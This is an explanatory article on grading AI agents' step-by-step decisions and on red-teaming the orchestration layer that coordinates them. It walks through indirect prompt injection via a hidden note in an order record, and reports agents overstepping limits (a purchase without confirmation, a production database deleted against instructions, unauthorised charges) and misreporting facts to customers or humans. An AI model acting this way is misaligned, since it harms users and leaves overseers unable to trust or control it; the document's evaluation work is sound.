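# Evaluating the decisions AI agents make along the way, and red-teaming the layer that coordinates them

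## What an agent run contains and what the orchestration layer does

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a search or a database query, receives the result, and chooses again until it stops. Companies use agents to write code, serve customers and operate ordinary software. Many systems now connect several agents through an orchestration layer, which is software that assigns tasks and controls what each agent may read or change. Evaluators grade the whole sequence of an agent's decisions, since bad decisions can still lead to a correct result. Red teams, which can be people or programs, attack the orchestration layer with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

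### The loop and the record it leaves

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an early and still useful description of the loop. At time t the agent has a context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which lists everything it has observed and done so far. The language model uses this context to pick an action aₜ. The environment, such as a database or website, returns a new observation, and both are added to the context. *ReAct* added another kind of action, the thought, which is text the model writes for itself. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it stays in the context and influences later choices. Apart from writing thoughts, the paper's question-answering agent could only search Wikipedia for an article, find a string in it, or finish with an answer.

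A step is one turn of this loop and consists of the agent's reasoning, its action, and the observation that comes back. A trajectory is the ordered list of steps (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) in one run, where sᵢ = (rᵢ, aᵢ, oᵢ). Some authors call it a trace or a transcript. The reasoning can be empty. For tasks with many actions, Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought, so a grader may not find reasoning for every action.

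An agent's trajectory is distinct from its outcome. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says in its last message that it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that testing "an agent" always means testing the model together with the program that feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls.

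### How an orchestrator divides the work

The orchestration layer is the software and prompts that route tasks, messages, memory and permissions among models, tools and agents. An attacker can target any of these. In a common design, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and combines their results. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small system of this type in *OMNI-LEAK*, with one worker that translated questions into database queries and another that sent email. Only the orchestrator had information about the other agents. Permissions depended on the user, so the database worker could access a private table only if the user had the right to see it.

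Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a larger system that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the work and stores the plan in memory, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens (word fragments). The lead agent then starts several workers in parallel, each with its own context, waits for their findings and decides whether to start more. Once it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

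A worker in this design depends on the message that the lead agent writes for it. Anthropic's engineers found that the message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. Early on, they let the lead agent send short instructions, such as one to research the semiconductor shortage. One worker then studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Testing the workers one at a time would not have revealed the fault, because each had interpreted its instructions reasonably and the fault was in the delegation. Companies accept such problems because the design can produce better results. On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 workers (both 2025 models) beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2%. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens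 as a chat.

### A refund, and two ways to score it

For example, a shop's orchestrator might handle refunds with two workers. The records agent can read orders and check them against the returns policy, but it cannot move money. The payments agent can issue refunds but cannot read orders. The shop requires five steps, in this order: look up the order, check that it is eligible, get the customer's confirmation, issue the refund, and report the result. The following table shows one run, without the agents' reasoning.

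| Step | Who acts | Action | Observation | Required step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records agent | Looks up the order | The order record | Look up order |
| 2 | Records agent | Looks up the order again | The same record | None |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Asks the customer to confirm | The customer agrees | Get confirmation |
| 4 | Payments agent | Issues the refund | The payment goes through | Issue refund |
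| 5 | Orchestrator | Reports to the customer | The customer receives the message | Report |

No agent checked whether the order was eligible. It was, so the customer got money the shop owed, and the final state is correct.

This run earns full marks on an outcome score, which depends only on the final answer or the final state of the environment. A process score depends on the steps, whatever the result. A process grader would find a repeated look-up, which wasted a little time, and a missing check. If the order had been ineligible, the same five steps would have paid a refund that the shop did not owe. The payments agent could not have caught the mistake, because it cannot read orders and relies on what the orchestrator sends it.

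The designers of outcome scores know about this gap. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built retail and airline tasks in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. A run scores 1 if the final database matches the only correct final database and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues noted that a run can score 1 even if the agent broke the policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. A run that reaches the correct final state while breaking a required rule is a corrupt success. They accepted this flaw because the check is fast and needs no human opinion, and the tasks were still hard enough for the models of 2024.

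Outside the laboratory, a skipped step can be the entire problem with an agent's run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

There is a reasonable case against grading steps, though. Anthropic's engineers observed that two agents can start from the same point and take different but equally valid paths, so one might search three sources and another ten. For agents that change stored data over many turns, the engineers had more success judging the final state than each turn. The refund run gives some support to both sides, because the agent missed the eligibility check but its second look-up was harmless. A grader who penalised every departure from the expected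 path would mark down both. It is more useful to debate which steps are compulsory, and the shop's policy can settle that for the eligibility check but not for the number of look-ups.

Many evaluations can use both scores. In Anthropic's guide, a sample test for a refund agent checks the end state (the ticket resolved, the refund processed) and also requires certain tool calls, including one to verify the customer's identity. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) goes further and proposes reporting separately on the outcome, the quality of the trajectory, and the agent's control decisions (its choices to act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm or recover).

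### One run and many

A single run is weak evidence of how the next one will go, because language models generate text partly at random. Evaluators therefore repeat each task and use one of two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces pass@k to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues; pass^k first appeared in τ-bench. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate patches and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits a shop whose agent handles refunds, since every customer expects the refund to go right.

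If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, then

pass^k = pᵏ and pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.8 of succeeding on each of k = 4 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding on all four (pass^4) is 0.8⁴ = 0.4096, or about 41%. Its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@4) is 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984, or about 99.8%.

That 41% applies to a task on which the agent has an 80% chance of success. Benchmarks average over many tasks, and the agent's chance can vary between them. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the rest. Its average is still 80%, but its pass^4 is (1 + 0.6⁴) / 2, or about 56%. Results on τ-bench show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If its chance had been 61% on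 every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so its failures must have clustered on particular tasks.

Evaluators also have to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of runs. If c of a task's n runs succeed, Yao and colleagues' unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. This is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. Eight successes in ten runs give 70/210, or 33%, for pass^4. Raising 8/10 to the fourth power would again give 41%, but this shortcut overstates pass^k on average.

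Pass^k combines an agent's success rate with its consistency. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately by averaging (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the agent's success rate on a task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. They also compare the mix and order of actions across repeated runs, because an agent whose trajectories vary is harder to audit even if it always succeeds. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Consistency can also affect rankings. In a snapshot of the τ-bench leaderboard, Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that pass^1 and pass^4 ranked systems differently.

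### Attacks and how to count them

Red-teaming drops the assumption, made so far, that nobody is trying to mislead the agents. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers.

Prompt injection is the attack that matters most for agents. Someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Naik and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, where the attacker writes to the model's input openly. In the shop, an attacker might hide instructions in a free-text note attached to an order. The records agent that reads the note cannot pay anyone. But the orchestrator acts on the records agent's reports, and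 the payments agent acts on the orchestrator's requests, so the hidden instructions can lead to a payment that the records agent had no permission to make.

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. The rate's accuracy depends on the test for success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 used the rate, but only five of the 76 had developed their own definition of harm. They also ran eight automated graders from this literature on the same 1,040 responses from two chat models. One researcher's hand labels gave success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, while the graders' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two of the graders disagreed about which model was easier to attack.

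Actions can be easier to judge than words. Naik and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the private data arrived at the attacker's email address, which they checked by exact text matching. This avoids disputes over what counts as harmful. It also makes the attack success rate conservative, because a run that leaked the data to a wrong address counted as a failure.

### Where the two practices come from

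Step-by-step grading developed in work on math problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained models at DeepMind on grade-school problems, giving feedback either on the final answer alone or on the reasoning as well. The two approaches produced similar rates of wrong final answers but differed in how often a correct answer rested on faulty reasoning. This happened at best 12.4% of the time for models trained directly on final answers with reinforcement learning, compared with 3.8% for the best process-based method. These figures rely on the judgments of human raters, who did not always agree.

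A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) scaled up the idea at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers used these labels to train a grader that scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct. On recent science and mathematics exams, using this grader to pick the best of 100 attempts gave the correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on final answers.

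The method has to be adapted for agents. A line of algebra either follows from the one before it or doesn't. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single agent action is less clear-cut, and that graders for agents have had to estimate it from how runs turn out. In the refund run, for example, the second look-up may be wasteful, or it may be a sensible precaution against a stale record.

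Red-teaming of language models started with single chatbots. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) used one model to write test questions for another and a classifier to flag offensive replies, finding tens of thousands. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an assistant to say something harmful and rated their own success from 0 to 4. In both projects, success depended on what the chatbot wrote, which was enough because a chatbot without tools could only write.

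A coordinated system can send the user an ordinary reply while one of its agents emails a file to a stranger. Naik and colleagues therefore scored the answer to the user's question and the data theft separately. An attack on such a system shows up in what the agents do, so a red team can score it only from the record of their steps, with the methods evaluators use on trajectories. In the refund run, for example, the orchestrator may have skipped the eligibility check through carelessness or because it followed an instruction in the order record. The customer's message and the shop's accounts would be the same either way, so an investigator would have to read what the look-ups returned and what the orchestrator did with it.

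## Comparing a run with a reference path or a list of subgoals

Scoring an agent's steps takes the least compute when a program does it without a judge (a language model that grades runs). An evaluator writes a reference path, the list of tool calls a good run should contain, and the program compares the agent's calls with it. For the refund, the reference path is the shop's five required steps: look up the order, check eligibility, get confirmation, issue the refund, and report. The evaluator then has to decide how much deviation to accept.

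### Matching rules, from strict to loose

Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents*, the manual for a commercial evaluation service, defines three rules that score a run 1 or 0. Exact match requires the same tool calls as the reference, in the same order, with no extras. In-order match requires every reference call in the right order but allows extra calls. Any-order match requires every reference call in any order and also allows extra calls.

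The software company LangChain describes slightly different rules in *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations*. An "unordered" match requires the same calls as the reference in any order, with no extras, so it is stricter than Google's any-order match despite the similar name. A "superset" match requires at least the reference calls and allows others, which makes it equivalent to Google's any-order match. A "subset" match allows only calls in the reference but doesn't require all of them. LangChain suggests using it to check that an agent stays within its expected scope.

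The table below applies these rules to three versions of the refund run, treating each action as a tool call. In the original run, the agent looked up the order twice and never checked eligibility. The second version keeps the repeated look-up but adds the check in the right place. In the third, the agent takes all five steps but checks eligibility only after paying.

| Rule | Original run | Check added | Check after payment |
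|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| In order, extras allowed | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Any order, no extras | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Any order, extras allowed (superset) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Subset, if repeats are allowed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Outcome score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only in-order matching passes the second run and fails the others, as the shop would want. Other tasks need different matching rules. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, from the manual for Google's Agent Development Kit, recommends exact matching for checking that an update has not changed an agent's established behaviour, and any-order matching for an agent that issues, say, five search queries. Exact matching would accept only one of the 120 possible orders of five different queries.

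Developers also have to decide whether the arguments, the values that the agent passes to a tool, must match. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if both the tool and the arguments are the same. IBM's agent-testing software likewise requires the expected inputs. In one example from Google Cloud's sample data, the reference path turns off device 2, but the agent turned off device 3. A comparison of tool names alone would pass that run. Comparing free-text arguments word for word can instead fail a correct run, because two search queries can mean the same thing in different words. LangChain lets developers adjust the comparison.

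### Precision and recall over tool calls

A pass-or-fail rule gives the same zero to a run that missed one call and a run that missed all of them. Precision and recall are more gradual:

precision = calls in the run that also appear in the reference / all calls in the run

recall = calls in the reference that also appear in the run / all calls in the reference

The original refund run has five calls. If the repeated look-up counts as a match only once, four of them match the reference, so precision is 4/5. Four of the five reference calls appear in the run, so recall is also 4/5. The run fails exact and in-order matching and has an outcome score of 1.

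As Google Cloud words its formula, precision counts every action that appears in the reference, even if the agent repeats it. The second look-up therefore counts, and precision would be 5/5. An agent could look up the same order a hundred times without lowering its precision.

Neither measure depends on the order of the calls, so the run that checked eligibility after paying gets 5/5 on both. They also give every call the same weight. An agent that did everything right but forgot to report the result would have a recall of 4/5, the same as the agent that skipped the eligibility check. Precision and recall are therefore more useful for finding which calls an agent tends to miss than for deciding whether a run was acceptable.

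### Subgoals and the OSWorld-Pro benchmark

Lists of calls suit agents that use a few well-defined tools. They work badly for an agent that operates a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard, because it can do the same task in different ways, such as saving a file through a menu or with a shortcut. Evaluators can instead list subgoals, which are intermediate results they can check separately, whichever actions led to them.

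Subgoals also allow partial credit, which Anthropic recommends for tasks with several parts in its guide to agent evaluations. In the guide's example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately.

In September 2026, researchers at NVIDIA applied this idea to long computer tasks in *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They divided 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals and collected 67,264 human labels on the steps agents took. The name refers to OSWorld, an older benchmark that mostly checks the files an agent produces by the end. On a long task, an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth may both score zero on such a check, because neither has produced the final file.

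The tasks fall into three groups: 117 use less common applications, 109 need at least four applications, and 79 run on unusual versions of Linux or its graphical interface. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, split each task into subgoals, each with one objective that needed one application and was either complete or not. People then corrected the lists and kept only tasks in which each subgoal depended on earlier ones. These tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals. An example in the annotators' instructions has four: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, change its title, and save the file under a new name.

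Annotators then went through recorded agent runs and answered four questions about every step:

1. Which subgoal, if any, was the agent working on?
2. Was that subgoal feasible in this environment?
3. Did the step make visible progress towards it?
4. Did the step complete it for the first time?

If the answer to the second question was "no", the answers to the third and fourth had to be "no" as well. Checking finished work did not count as progress. In the presentation task, clicking the "New Slide" button counted as progress, but it completed the second subgoal only if the required slide appeared.

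Twenty-five annotators and reviewers spent more than 5,000 hours in total on the labelling. Reviewers labelled each run themselves before they saw the annotator's answers, and they sent the work back if the two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of steps. Agreement before discussion was high. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.847 for feasibility to 0.987 for the subgoal the agent was working on.

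### What the OSWorld-Pro scores measure

Wang and colleagues ran 14 models on the tasks. The table gives results for eight of them.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
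| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.0% | 67.9% | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | 7.3 | 22.5 |
| Minimax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 21.2 | 80.7 |

Wang and colleagues compare two measures of Claude Opus 5's performance on OSWorld. The agent's final result passed an automatic check on 83.4% of tasks. It completed every subgoal that human annotators considered feasible on 75.7% of tasks, a measure that gives no partial credit. GPT-5.6-Sol judged which subgoals were complete and matched the human verdict on 94.1% of them.

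The tasks also differ, needing 3.45 applications on average in OSWorld-Pro and 1.34 in OSWorld. The 7.7-point gap therefore doesn't show how many bad runs an outcome score passes. To measure that, evaluators would have to apply both scores to the same runs.

Small differences within the table also mean little, because each model ran each task only once, and with 305 tasks a score near 76% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The top five models' scores are too close to rank them with any confidence.

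The column for individual subgoals measures partial credit and gives a different ranking. GPT-5.6-Luna completed 93.2% of feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, although Opus 5 finished slightly more whole tasks. Opus 5 may have missed more subgoals in each task it failed. If every task had the same number of feasible subgoals, a failed Opus 5 run would have missed about 59% of them on average, and a failed Luna run about 27%. A user who can finish a half-done job by hand might prefer Luna, which also cost $0.51 per task versus $3.36 for Opus 5.

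The step labels show things an outcome score would not, including the reasons for some failures. Only 39.0% of Minimax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and Minimax M3 often missed the button it was aiming for. Wang and colleagues also found wasted steps in successful runs. In one, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Models also differed in how soon they gave up on infeasible subgoals. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on one before moving on, while Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

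OSWorld 2.0 reports both whole-task and partial scores for the same agents. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning effort has a binary score of 44.33% and a partial score of 77.67%.

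The binary and partial scores can rank even two settings of the same model differently. When Opus 5's effort setting went up from "high" to "xhigh", the model passed more checkpoints (its partial score rose from 68.92% to 73.11%) but finished fewer tasks (its binary score fell from 36.89% to 33.33%). A developer who reports only one of these scores should therefore say which one.

Wang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5, a newer model. It succeeded on 86.0% of tasks in the corrected version of OSWorld, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). That figure measures only outcomes, so it cannot show whether Fable 5 also wastes fewer steps.

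### The objection that many paths are valid

Most tasks have several good solutions, but an evaluator who writes a reference path usually has only one in mind. An agent that solves the task in a different or better way then loses points for not matching it. Anthropic's 2026 guide calls checks for a fixed sequence of tool calls "too rigid" and says it is often better to grade what the agent produced. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also warns against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, although exact matching is the default in Google's Agent Development Kit.

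Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test after finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic's engineers thought this solution was better for the user than the expected one, but the airline might have disagreed. A path that the test's designer didn't anticipate can be an improvement or an abuse, and a good result for the user isn't enough to tell which.

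Grading only the results, on the other hand, would give full marks to all three refund runs, including the two in which the shop paid before anyone had checked eligibility. Evaluators can constrain the path in several ways without prescribing every step.

### Matching only the mandatory steps

One solution is for the shop to shorten the reference to three calls, in order: check eligibility, get confirmation, issue the refund. In-order matching would then accept any number of look-ups and still fail both bad runs. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent is similar. It requires only the identity check, a refund of at most $100, and a confirmation message, and it leaves most of the remaining path open. The $100 limit also avoids the problem with arguments, because it accepts a range of values instead of one.

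This seems the best choice where a written policy already lists the compulsory steps. But because the rule allows additional calls, it does not catch harmful ones. An agent that issued the refund twice would pass, so the shop would also need a rule against a second payment.

OSWorld-Pro's subgoals give agents similar freedom, because agents can use any clicks that produce the required slide. But its annotators removed tasks whose subgoals they could not arrange in a dependent sequence. The benchmark therefore cannot show how well subgoal lists work when the parts of a task can be done in several orders.

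### Building a reference from several plans

Another solution is to use more than one reference. In *DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reference plans before a run starts. It receives the task, the available tools and information about the starting state, but no reference solution or hidden tests. The target is six candidate plans that take different approaches. A program discards any plan that names a missing tool, has steps that depend on each other in a circle, or passes incompatible data between steps.

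A subgoal stays if it appears in a majority of the remaining plans, which means at least four out of six. A similar majority rule decides which subgoals must come before others. If all six refund plans included the eligibility check and two repeated the look-up, the check would stay and the repeat would be dropped. The result is a graph in which some subgoals have a fixed order and others do not. During the run, an agent can complete a subgoal only after its prerequisites. Automatic checks or a judge then score the stretch of the run that led up to that subgoal.

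Shi and colleagues compared their generated graphs with ones experts had written for ToolSandbox, a benchmark of tasks such as managing calendars and sending messages. The generated graphs contained 81.9% of the experts' tool operations, and 84.0% of the operations they contained were also in the experts' graphs. They included only 75.3% of the actions that experts had marked as dangerous, which is low for a safety check. Voting also does not fully remove the original objection, since an agent with a sound but unusual plan can still lose marks for skipping a subgoal that most of the plans share.

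The paper's main result is that DynSTEER separates models more clearly than a single score for the whole run. It measures this with

DS = (σ / μ) × √(share of model pairs more than one point apart),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the models' average scores. With four models, DynSTEER raised DS by 85% on ToolSandbox, to 0.0500. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs, the rise was 164%, to 0.0857.

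However, a wider spread is not necessarily more accurate. On SWE-bench Pro, two of the six pairs of models switched order, and DS provides no way to tell which ranking was right. Only 39 of the 100 sampled tasks were left after Shi and colleagues removed those with technical failures.

Most of DynSTEER's gain also seems to come from a different feature, its rule for stopping a run after a dangerous action, a very low score or 16 observations without progress. In a test on 100 ToolSandbox tasks, DS was 0.0528 for DynSTEER, 0.0286 for DynSTEER without the stopping rule and 0.0228 for whole-run scoring. The results are better evidence for stopping hopeless runs early than for building references by vote.

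### Doing without a reference

Evaluators can also replace the reference with a list of statements for a judge to check. In the Agent Development Kit, the judge answers yes or no to each statement, such as whether the agent looked up a place's coordinates before requesting its weather. The kit runs the judge several times and takes the majority answer. The shop could write a single statement, that an agent checked eligibility before any payment, without restricting the agents' other choices.

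Some software combines the two approaches. In Strands Agents' *Trajectory Evaluator*, the judge can call exact, in-order and any-order matching as tools while it applies the developer's criteria. One sample set of criteria gives full marks for the right sequence, half marks for the right tools in the wrong order, and nothing if a step is missing. Half marks would be too generous for an agent that paid a refund before checking eligibility, but they might be reasonable for a search agent that formatted its results too early.

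Unlike a matching program, a model judge can accept a good path that nobody predicted. But it takes more compute because it requires a model call, it can misread the run, and it may not return the same answer every time.

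## Checking each step against the rules the agent was given

A reference path lists tool calls, but many of a company's rules concern other things, such as what staff may promise a customer or which fees need the customer's consent. An agent can make every expected call in the right order and still break these rules. Two evaluation methods from 2026 therefore compare the whole run, including the agent's messages, with the written policy. Their main use is to find corrupt successes such as the original refund run.

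### Comparing what an agent read, did and said

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) presents Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which sorts an agent's actions into three kinds. A read retrieves information, such as an order record. A write changes something, such as a customer's account balance. A communicate action sends a message to the user. A grader can compare these actions with one another, with the policy the agent received at the start, and with the results its tools returned. This gives four consistency checks, shown here with invented failures from the refund shop.

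| Check | What the grader compares | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | The agent's actions and the policy | Paying before anyone checks eligibility |
| Policy faithfulness | Statements about the rules and the policy | Promising 60 days for returns when the policy allows 30 |
| Execution consistency | Claims about actions and the actions themselves | Reporting a refund that no agent issued |
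| Data faithfulness | Facts in messages and the tool results | Quoting $50 for an item that the record lists at $40 |

A program that matches tool calls could catch the first failure and would detect the missing refund in the third. It would miss the other two, because in both the mistake is in the wording of a message.

Two further checks cover the customer's side: whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes, and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six checks gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the method multiplies them all by the ordinary outcome score:

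gated success = task success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × respect for the user's wishes × questions answered

One failed check reduces the whole product to zero, however well the agent did otherwise. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), an earlier benchmark for agents that operate websites, uses the same kind of gate. Its "Completion under Policy" measure credits a task only if the agent finishes it with no violations in any of six categories.

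In the original refund run, the customer got the right money but nobody checked eligibility. Assuming the agents' messages were accurate, the gated score is 1 × 0 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 0. The run that checked eligibility only after paying also gets 0. The run that checked eligibility before paying gets 1, since its repeated look-up affects none of the six checks. Procedure-Aware Evaluation scores wasted calls separately, under efficiency. In-order matching gave the same verdicts, but the shop had to write a reference path for it, which the gated score doesn't require.

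Cao and colleagues define communicate actions as messages to users, so a shop with several agents would have to extend the method to messages between agents. The orchestrator's messages to the payments agent need the same scrutiny because the payments agent cannot check them.

### How many successes pass the gate

Cao and colleagues applied the gate to the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 in the retail and airline domains, running each task four times. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer. GPT-5 acted as judge, with access to the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript.

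| Domain and model | Success, original | Success, gated | Corrupt share of successes | Pass^4, original | Pass^4, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Retail, Kimi | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Retail, Mistral | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Airline, Kimi | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
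| Airline, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt. The gate also changed a ranking. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on outcome but lower on the gated score. Choosing between the two by outcome alone would have favored Mistral, which broke rules in three of every four successful runs.

Pass^4 fell further than the single-run rate, partly because four clean runs are harder to get than one. About 73% of GPT-5's retail successes were clean. If every success had the same independent chance of being clean, the gate would have cut pass^4 from 0.58 to about 0.17. It fell only to 0.24, which suggests that GPT-5's violations cluster on particular tasks.

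### What the corrupt successes looked like

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and agreed with the judge on 124 (95%). Removing the false alarms changes the results little. For example, GPT-5's corrupt share in the airline domain drops from about 27% to 25%.

Some of these runs would have cost a customer money. In one, Mistral told a customer that a cabin upgrade would cost $69, a figure it had not looked up. The customer agreed, and the agent made the change and charged $209 to the customer's gift card. The run earned full marks because the upgrade was the one the benchmark expected. In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which listed a regular membership, but passed the case to a human with a note describing the customer as a Gold member.

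Other violations were much milder. In one run, Kimi said that basic economy tickets cannot be modified but didn't mention that customers can upgrade the cabin. The gate gives this run a zero, the same score as the run with the $209 charge. Cao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest weighting violations by operational risk. Without that weighting, the 27–78% range includes every run with a violation, however minor, and doesn't show how many of them a company would need to reverse or apologise for.

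A few cases revealed faults in the benchmark. In one GPT-5 run, the agent correctly refused a forbidden cancellation and offered to book a new flight, which the policy allowed. The simulated customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not book it. The run scored 1 because the benchmark's correct outcome was an unchanged database. Booking the flight would have scored 0, even though it was arguably the best service the customer could have had.

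A bigger worry is that the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested and came out best. The manual check can't show whether GPT-5 judged its own runs more leniently, because Cao and colleagues read only the successes it had flagged and would have missed any violations it overlooked. The swap in rank between Kimi and Mistral is safer evidence, since neither was the judge.

### Turning a system prompt into rules

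Procedure-Aware Evaluation gives the judge the whole policy at once. AgentPex, a tool that Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, built at Microsoft Research, first breaks the instructions into separate rules. It works in three stages:

1. It converts the record of a run into a standard form containing the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), the descriptions of its tools, and all the messages.
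2. A language model extracts rules that the instructions state explicitly. Some govern what the agent may say, some the order of steps, some the forbidden sequences of calls, and some the arguments of each call. The model also predicts a plan and a final state for the particular task.
3. Seven evaluators, all using a language model as judge, score the run from 0 to 100. Six of them cover the four types of rule, the plan and the final state. The seventh checks that the values the agent passed to its tools really came from the conversation.

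AgentPex then combines the scores. Critical evaluators have a weight of 3, important ones 2 and low-priority ones 1, and

aggregate = the smaller of (the weighted average of all scores) and (the lowest critical score).

Suppose two critical evaluators give scores of 90 and 40, and an important one gives 100. The weighted average is (3 × 90 + 3 × 40 + 2 × 100) / 8 = 73.75, but the lowest critical score caps the aggregate at 40. The cap prevents high scores elsewhere from hiding a serious failure, but unlike the gate, it doesn't reduce every failure to zero.

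Its usefulness depends on which evaluators are critical. Sharma and colleagues always treat the predicted plan and the rules about what the agent says as critical. They treat rules about the order of steps, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account, as "important", a lower rating. If two critical evaluators give 100 and the step-order evaluator gives 40, the aggregate is 85.

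A style fault can produce the same score of 85. In one airline run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cancelled two duplicate bookings as the customer asked and received a perfect outcome score. But AgentPex had extracted 68 rules about what the agent could say, one of which banned subjective comments, and the agent remarked that the customer's itinerary now made more sense. The evaluator gave a score of 85 because of this and three similar phrases, and that score capped the aggregate.

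In the refund shop example, the skipped eligibility check would lower the score for the order of steps, but it would trigger the cap only if the predicted plan also included the check and the plan's evaluator detected the omission. A shop using AgentPex would do better to mark the eligibility rule itself as critical.

### What AgentPex found

Sharma and colleagues tested AgentPex on 424 runs of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom domain. The runs came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have since replaced. Of 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule.

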